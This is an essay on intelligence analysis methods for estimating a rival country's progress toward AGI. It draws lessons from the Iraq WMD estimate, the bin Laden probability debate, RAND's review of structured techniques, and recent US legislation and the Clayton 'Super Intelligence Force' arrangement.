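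A conclusion built on several likely judgments can itself be unlikely. Suppose that each of three judgments has a 70% chance of being right if the one below it is right, and that nothing else supports the conclusion. The chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, which is "unlikely" in ICD 203's terms even though each step is "likely". An assessment of R could easily layer judgments in the same way: the new cluster is for training one giant model, the model is part of a bid for AGI, and the bid will succeed by 2030. The last step also depends on whether AGI is feasible, which an analyst might consider much less than 70% likely.

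The WMD Commission criticized a similar problem in the short daily articles that the agencies wrote for the president. Frequent reports on one subject seemed to confirm a claim even when they all came from the same source. The commission also said that one of the main causes of the failure was that the agencies had not made clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions.

### Would a technique have helped?

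The agencies had ways of challenging assumptions in 2002 but did not use them. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that nobody had set up a red team (a group that attacks a judgment or argues from the adversary's side), appointed a devil's advocate, or otherwise tried to question whether Iraq had active weapons programs. The CIA taught new analysts to question key assumptions, but the senators thought this was the first lesson analysts neglected. The closest thing to an outside check was a study of the aluminum tubes by CIA contractors, who finished it in one day using only information the CIA gave them. The senators called it an example of groupthink.

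Haste was part of the reason. Officials began work by September 12 and approved the estimate on October 1, though such estimates typically take three to six months. They skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman of the council in charge said that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. That was a poor reason to skip the review, and it was not quite true, because two departments disagreed about the tubes.

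The Iraq case can't show whether structured techniques work. A key assumptions check would probably have listed "Iraq resumed weapons work after the inspectors left in 1998" as an assumption, and analysts would have had to admit that they had little direct evidence for it. They might well have kept believing it. The commission thought the agencies would have found it very hard to get Iraq completely right, but should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know. The most likely benefit was a change from "has" to "may have", which would have mattered a great deal to a Congress deciding whether to authorize a war.

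One of the commission's 74 recommendations was that the new Director of National Intelligence should encourage analysts to generate alternative hypotheses and create offices for independent analysis. The senators restated an older rule that analysts must tell policymakers what they know, what they don't know and what they think. The standards that became ICD 203 followed within three years.

### Bin Laden, 2011

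By the spring of 2011 the CIA had traced a courier who had worked for Osama bin Laden to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. A tall man walked in the garden but never left the compound, and nobody had a clear picture of his face. President Obama asked how likely it was that the man was bin Laden.

In *The Finish* (2012), the journalist Mark Bowden reports that the leader of the CIA team put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound at 95%. Many analysts were at about 80%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%, and some reviewers said 40% or even 30%. Obama found the discussion confusing and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

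Analysts may disagree because they have different information, read the same information differently or started with different beliefs. Morell told the president that everyone had seen the same intelligence and that the difference came from experience. The counterterrorism analysts had had years of success against al-Qaeda, while he had lived through the failure over Iraq and knew how badly a good circumstantial case could turn out. If he and the team leader gave every clue the same weight, their odds before seeing the clues must have differed by a factor of about 13, because the team leader's 95% is odds of 19 to 1 and Morell's 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1.

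The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser analyzed the episode in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), arguing that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into one figure that is clearer and logically equivalent. The simple average of 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% is about 69%, well above a coin toss. But a simple average weights every opinion equally. If the reviewers gave low figures because someone had told them to be skeptical, the president should have given those figures less weight.

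An average also doesn't show how far the estimate might move. Friedman and Zeckhauser think statements of confidence are most useful when they show a decision-maker how much new information could shift the probability. Everybody in one group might say 69%, while estimates in another range from 40% to 95% but average the same. For a decision that can't wait, the two averages are equivalent. A president who could wait a month would want to know why the second group was divided. A better photograph might settle a disagreement about the man's height, but another month of photographs would change little if the members disagreed about how far to trust circumstantial evidence in general.

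American forces found bin Laden in the house on the night of May 1–2. The outcome favors the higher estimates, but Morell's 60% was not wrong, since he also thought bin Laden was probably there. One result can't show who judged the evidence best. Everyone had stated a number openly, but their estimates still differed, and the president replaced them with his own. He might have been less confused if each official had also said how likely they would have considered such a case before looking at the evidence about the courier.

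### How AGI differs

In each case, an earlier mistake shaped the prior. Team B was reacting to the agencies' underestimates of Soviet missiles in the 1960s. In 2002 the analysts were determined not to underestimate Iraq again, as they had before 1991, and in 2011 Morell was determined not to repeat the mistake of 2002. Errors in either direction could influence AGI analysts. Someone who remembers how often forecasters have underestimated AI lately will want a higher prior, while someone who remembers Iraq in 2002 will demand more evidence before raising an alarm.

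No one has inspected an AGI program, successful or failed, so analysts choosing between assumptions about AGI can't learn from past cases how such a program looks from outside or how often one that looks serious succeeds. In 2002, by contrast, nobody doubted that centrifuges could enrich uranium, and inspectors had examined Iraq's old nuclear program in person. After the invasion, other investigators could search the country and report who had been right. The closest parallel to AGI is the submarine detector, whose feasibility was also in doubt. Team B wrongly took the lack of a result as a sign of a possible secret success.

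In 2002 the agencies were asking about Iraq's purchases and scientists, whereas an estimate of R includes a judgment about domestic companies, some of which want government contracts or lighter regulation. Team B's request for scientists of "indisputable neutrality" was reasonable for submarines. It would also be reasonable for AGI, but harder to meet because, as RAND's players noted, most AI experts work for private companies.

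## Do intelligence agencies use these techniques, and would they use them on AGI?

After the intelligence failure over Iraq, US agencies trained their analysts in structured techniques and wrote the rules on assumptions into a directive. The best public evidence on whether analysts used the techniques is about a decade old. For the RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2017), Artner, Girven and Bruce looked for signs of the techniques in finished papers on the agencies' internal websites.

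### One assumptions check in 63 papers

A review of 63 U.S. intelligence papers found that 18, or 29%, used a structured technique. These included six of 29 long CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 and four of 14 papers that the National Intelligence Council published that month. The council writes joint assessments for all the agencies. The other eight were among 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013. Ten of the 18 used scenarios, only one used a key assumptions check, and none mentioned analysis of competing hypotheses.

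Some analysts may have used a technique without saying so. Artner and colleagues think this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, because nearly all of them had a note describing how the analysts did the research. The sample was small and, as they say, doesn't represent the agencies' work as a whole. It may well overstate how often the agencies use these techniques, since it left out the short, urgent papers for which analysts are least likely to use them.

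Analysts who used a technique considered more possible outcomes and usually separated their assumptions from their judgments more clearly. Those who didn't use one tended to give a single forecast in which the present situation or trend continued, without stating or questioning their assumptions. For AGI, it isn't obvious what "continuing" means. An analyst who extends the recent trend in AI capabilities will expect AGI fairly soon, while one who assumes that next year will look like this year won't mention it, and both would think they were being cautious.

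The comparison can't show that the techniques made analysts more accurate. The reviewers judged quality themselves and didn't check whether the forecasts came true. Better analysts may also be more inclined to use the techniques.

The one paper built on an assumptions check is a good model for AGI. It identifies four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each, it weighs the evidence on both sides, notes gaps in knowledge, considers whether the assumption was once true but no longer is, and works out what would follow if it were wrong. For each assumption, an appendix also gives a confidence level, records dissents and states how much the conclusion depends on it. An analyst who did this for "AGI is reachable by 2030" would have exposed the feasibility prior separately from the number.

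But assumptions stayed hidden even in some papers that used a technique. Most scenario papers didn't explain how the scenarios were developed, and their signposts were sometimes too vague to observe. In one CIA paper, a Team A and a Team B argued for different political outcomes in a foreign country, but readers couldn't tell whether the analysts really disagreed or were playing roles. If Analysts A and B published their papers on Country R that way, a policymaker might mistake a real dispute about AI for an exercise. Many of the council's papers listed key assumptions at the front but offered no alternatives to them. One memo depended on an unchecked assumption that the reviewers thought was open to challenge.

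### Why analysts skip them

Almost everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts find the techniques too slow, especially for short papers on current events. Advocates reply that using one early saves time later, when editors and other agencies review the draft. The time objection may be weaker for AGI, because the prior on whether AGI is feasible is the same whichever country an analyst studies. One group could check it and every country desk could use the result.

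Another reason is that, according to Artner and colleagues, senior officials probably lack the time or inclination to retrace the logic behind several opposing outcomes when a paper has no clear bottom line. They suggest that agencies might circulate some papers based on these techniques only among analysts and working-level officials. That would suit a long matrix, but if the feasibility prior appeared only in the internal version, the person deciding on a crash program would not see it.

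Some critics think the techniques leave out expert intuition or can't keep up with fast-changing events. Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock make the broadest criticism in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018). They argue that most techniques treat bias as if it ran in only one direction, so an exercise meant to cure overconfidence can produce underconfidence, and agencies have no way to measure when they have overcorrected. They also question whether breaking a problem into parts makes judgment more consistent, because each part needs its own judgment and each judgment adds some random error.

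Both points apply to AGI. Analyst E more than doubled their prior after reading four vivid stories, and an agency with no measure of bias couldn't tell whether the change corrected a bias or went too far. An analyst filling in the five-by-four matrix for Country R's intentions makes 20 judgments, and might make any of them differently a week later. The timeline table is less exposed to this problem because A and B each need only two weights and two conditional probabilities.

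Defenders of the techniques had answered some of these criticisms before 2018. Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote a standard textbook on the techniques, argued that a technique has "face validity" if it targets a proven problem in human thinking and seems to work. This is a weak test, since the ACH course given to the British trainees would have passed it. Heuer and Pherson also answered Tetlock's criticism of scenarios by saying that agencies don't use scenarios to make predictions. Sundri Khalsa, a Marine Corps intelligence specialist, cited research from medicine, oil exploration and other fields in which combining a systematic procedure with intuition improved results. Few of those studies tested the techniques that intelligence analysts use.

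Critics and defenders have little evidence because the agencies hardly measured the techniques' use or effects. Heuer said in 2009 that no agency had the authority or resources to test the techniques systematically. In 2014, RAND's interviews suggested that no agency routinely tracked how often analysts used them or what difference they made.

### What Congress has asked for

Congress has since addressed both analytic standards and AGI, though mostly in separate texts. The fiscal 2026 defense act, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, the committee must study technologies that could lead to AGI and examine any pursuit of AGI by adversaries. Its report is due by January 31, 2027. The duties DefenseScoop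 lists do not include giving a probability or date for AGI.

Section 603 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would put ICD 203 into law, including the directive's requirement to state a linchpin assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong. An intelligence director could then not drop that requirement without going back to Congress. The Senate Intelligence Committee recommended on August 5 that the Senate pass the bill. Section 603 doesn't mention AGI.

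Under section 603, most papers would also need a separate passage explaining their sourcing, uncertainties, assumptions and alternatives. Papers of under 300 words are exempt, and so is anything written for the President's Daily Brief. Readers are most likely to see a bare headline in these formats, and the WMD Commission criticized the daily articles before the Iraq war for giving a misleading impression. Both formats would still have to state their linchpin assumptions. This needn't take much room, since the model paragraph on Country R has fewer than 200 words.

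Agency heads would also have to develop metrics for how well their analysts follow the standards, and report to Congress on analytic performance. That would begin to fill the gap RAND found, although measuring compliance doesn't show whether it improves judgment. Analysts would also have to open with a clear main message. A and B could comply with the one-line conditional summary they both accept, but an editor might decide that it doesn't count as a message and ask for a single number.

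The most direct proposal to monitor a rival's AGI program came from a member of the House in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would have the Pentagon's chief AI officer set up a cell to monitor China's progress towards AGI and report on adversaries' military AI at least once a year. The office would also define tiers of AGI and run scenario exercises. At least half the technical staff working on AGI would need graduate-level education in AI or equivalent experience, which is sensible because they would have to judge feasibility. The cell would keep a classified database of Chinese military AI programs that included "assessed capability timelines", the closest any of the texts comes to requiring a date. But such a timeline could hide a feasibility prior just as A's 48% does.

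With Honor Action (2026), an advocacy group, had sent senators nearly the same text in March. It also asked them to add AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China. Its draft would require officials to describe the most relevant Chinese laboratories, researchers, data centers and energy projects, and to compare China's progress with that of US companies, but not to say whether anyone was likely to reach AGI.

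The group's letter defines AGI differently in its two proposals. For the annual report, AGI is a system that performs at least as well as a human in most economically valuable cognitive tasks. For the cell, it has to match human experts across many domains, including cyberattacks and self-improvement. A Chinese system could therefore count as AGI in one Pentagon document and not in the other. The annual report would also count any system that the defense secretary designated as AGI because it could alter the strategic balance. Officials could then decide that a system is AGI based on its strategic importance.

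| Text | Status | What it covers | Must officials say how likely AGI is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering committee in the fiscal 2026 defense act | law | paths to AGI and adversaries' pursuit of it | no |
| Section 603 of the Senate intelligence bill | committee recommended passage in August 2026 | all assumptions that carry an argument | only if analysts recognize it as one |
| Harrigan's amendment | proposed in June 2026 | China's progress, and tiers of AGI | no |
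| With Honor Action's draft for the China report | proposed in March 2026 | China's progress, alone and against US companies | no |

One more sentence could fix each of these texts. It would require any official who assesses a rival's progress towards AGI to state separately when they think anyone could build AGI, and with what probability.

Officials may soon need such a sentence when they decide on export licenses. Section 709 of the Senate bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to analyze the risks of an export license for AI technology at least 90 days before the Commerce Department granted it. Two such analyses of the same license could differ as much as A's and B's headlines did over the chip embargo, for reasons unrelated to the buyer.

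### The evidence at home

US intelligence agencies exist to study foreign powers, but much of the best evidence about whether AGI is feasible comes from American laboratories. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Section 609 of the Senate bill would narrow the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. There are good reasons for such limits, which protect Americans from their own spy agencies, but they leave analysts without the most useful evidence on AGI feasibility.

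The usual answer is a net assessment, which compares both sides instead of describing only the adversary. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment made these comparisons for decades, beginning with the United States and the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed in March 2025 and asked for a plan to rebuild it.

For Country R, a net assessment would start with what the policymaker's own laboratories can do now and how fast they are improving, which bears on the weights in the timeline table. The assessment would then measure how long R's laboratories usually take to match a result achieved elsewhere. Suppose one of the policymaker's laboratories demonstrates the system in mid-2029. If R is typically a year behind, it will have the system about six months before the deadline. If R is typically two years behind, it will miss the deadline by about six months. Without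 some measure of that lag, the 45% that A and B give R for 2029–30 is largely a guess.

Estimating the lag requires good data on both countries. Comparing published models could mislead if either country's laboratories kept their best ones private, and a past lag may not hold if R loses access to chips or steals a model. Still, a net assessment would at least put the evidence about AI and the evidence about R in the same paper.

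The bill would give agencies a few ways to learn from domestic laboratories. Five agencies would each send two employees a year to technology companies on one-year fellowships. The National Security Agency's AI security center would offer outside researchers a place to test models before release. Harrigan's amendment includes rotations of at least 90 days at leading AI laboratories. These arrangements would probably make analysts better informed, but they might also make them think more like their hosts, who tend to expect AGI sooner than other specialists do. An analyst back from a fellowship should say where the AGI dates in a paper came from.

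AI tools could also influence an assessment's assumptions about AGI. If an analyst asks a language model to suggest assumptions or fill in the weights, the answer may reflect the model's training data, which could include a great deal of writing by people who expect AGI soon. Section 703 of the bill calls for a review of how agencies label information that AI has generated or modified. A label would show that AI was used, but not which assumptions about AGI shaped the output.

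### An intelligence director in charge of AI policy

Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, became Director of National Intelligence in August 2026. On October 4, President Trump put him in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Trump said its task is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group has 120 days to write about AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. Clayton therefore oversees the agencies that estimate how close China is to advanced AI while leading the effort to stay ahead of China.

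The arrangement could compromise the estimates. Hastings-Woodhouse advised separating the people who assess foreign progress from those building AGI at home. Clayton is responsible for American leadership in AI, though he isn't building it himself, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, notes that he will now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) quotes him rejecting a pause in AI development because other countries are continuing. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. That remark rests on the assumption that being first brings a large and lasting advantage, which specialists dispute. Section 603 would forbid shaping an intelligence product to suit a policy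 preference, but analysts who know what their director thinks may adjust their judgments without being told.

Some may already be doing so on other subjects. The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’*, an investigation from November 2026, cites two former officials and a current one who say that some analysts avoid writing assessments at odds with White House views. They didn't say which topics the analysts were avoiding, so this is not evidence about AI. The investigation also found that the CIA had stopped writing assessments jointly with the National Intelligence Council, though a later version quoted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* adds that it has resumed joint work on some. A difference like the one between A and B ought to surface in joint papers. These problems began under Clayton's predecessor, and the CIA says it participates fully in the council's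 work.

The direction of the pressure is hard to predict. A director who wanted money and light regulation for American AI might welcome an alarming estimate of China's AI progress, while one who had to show that the United States was still ahead might prefer a reassuring estimate.

There is also a good case for the arrangement. Clayton may be the official best placed to assemble a net assessment, since he has the foreign reporting and now has a mandate to deal with American AI companies. The group's charter reportedly includes the question of whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Such reports would help analysts judge whether R had stolen a model, and a theft could shorten R's lag more than years of its own research. Clayton has never been an AI researcher or a technology executive, so he hasn't built a career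 on AGI arriving soon or late. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reports mostly positive reviews of his work on the task force so far, and The Straits Times credits him with resuming some of the briefings that had stopped. As a former securities regulator, he may also see the value of making people disclose the assumptions behind their numbers.

The case against the dual role seems stronger. The White House could get the main benefit without it, by having one official gather evidence from American companies and pass it to the agencies without also making that official responsible for winning. Lost independence is harder to replace, because if the intelligence director's estimate of China supports his own task force's policy, skeptics will discount it even when the analysts have done everything right.

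The new vocabulary could cause confusion as well. On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications where the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. If analysts followed the order, their judgment that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 would become a judgment that it aims to lead in super intelligence by then. Some readers would think the agencies expected machines far beyond human ability within four years, even though analysts had learned nothing new about China. The order also calls for a proposed federal definition of the term. A definition that separated today's systems from AGI, and AGI from anything beyond it, would remove much of the confusion.

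If the 120 days began with the announcement, Clayton's group must report around February 1, 2027, a day after the Pentagon's steering committee is due to report. The two reports will be an early sign of whether officials are willing to say how soon they think AGI is possible and whose evidence they are relying on.
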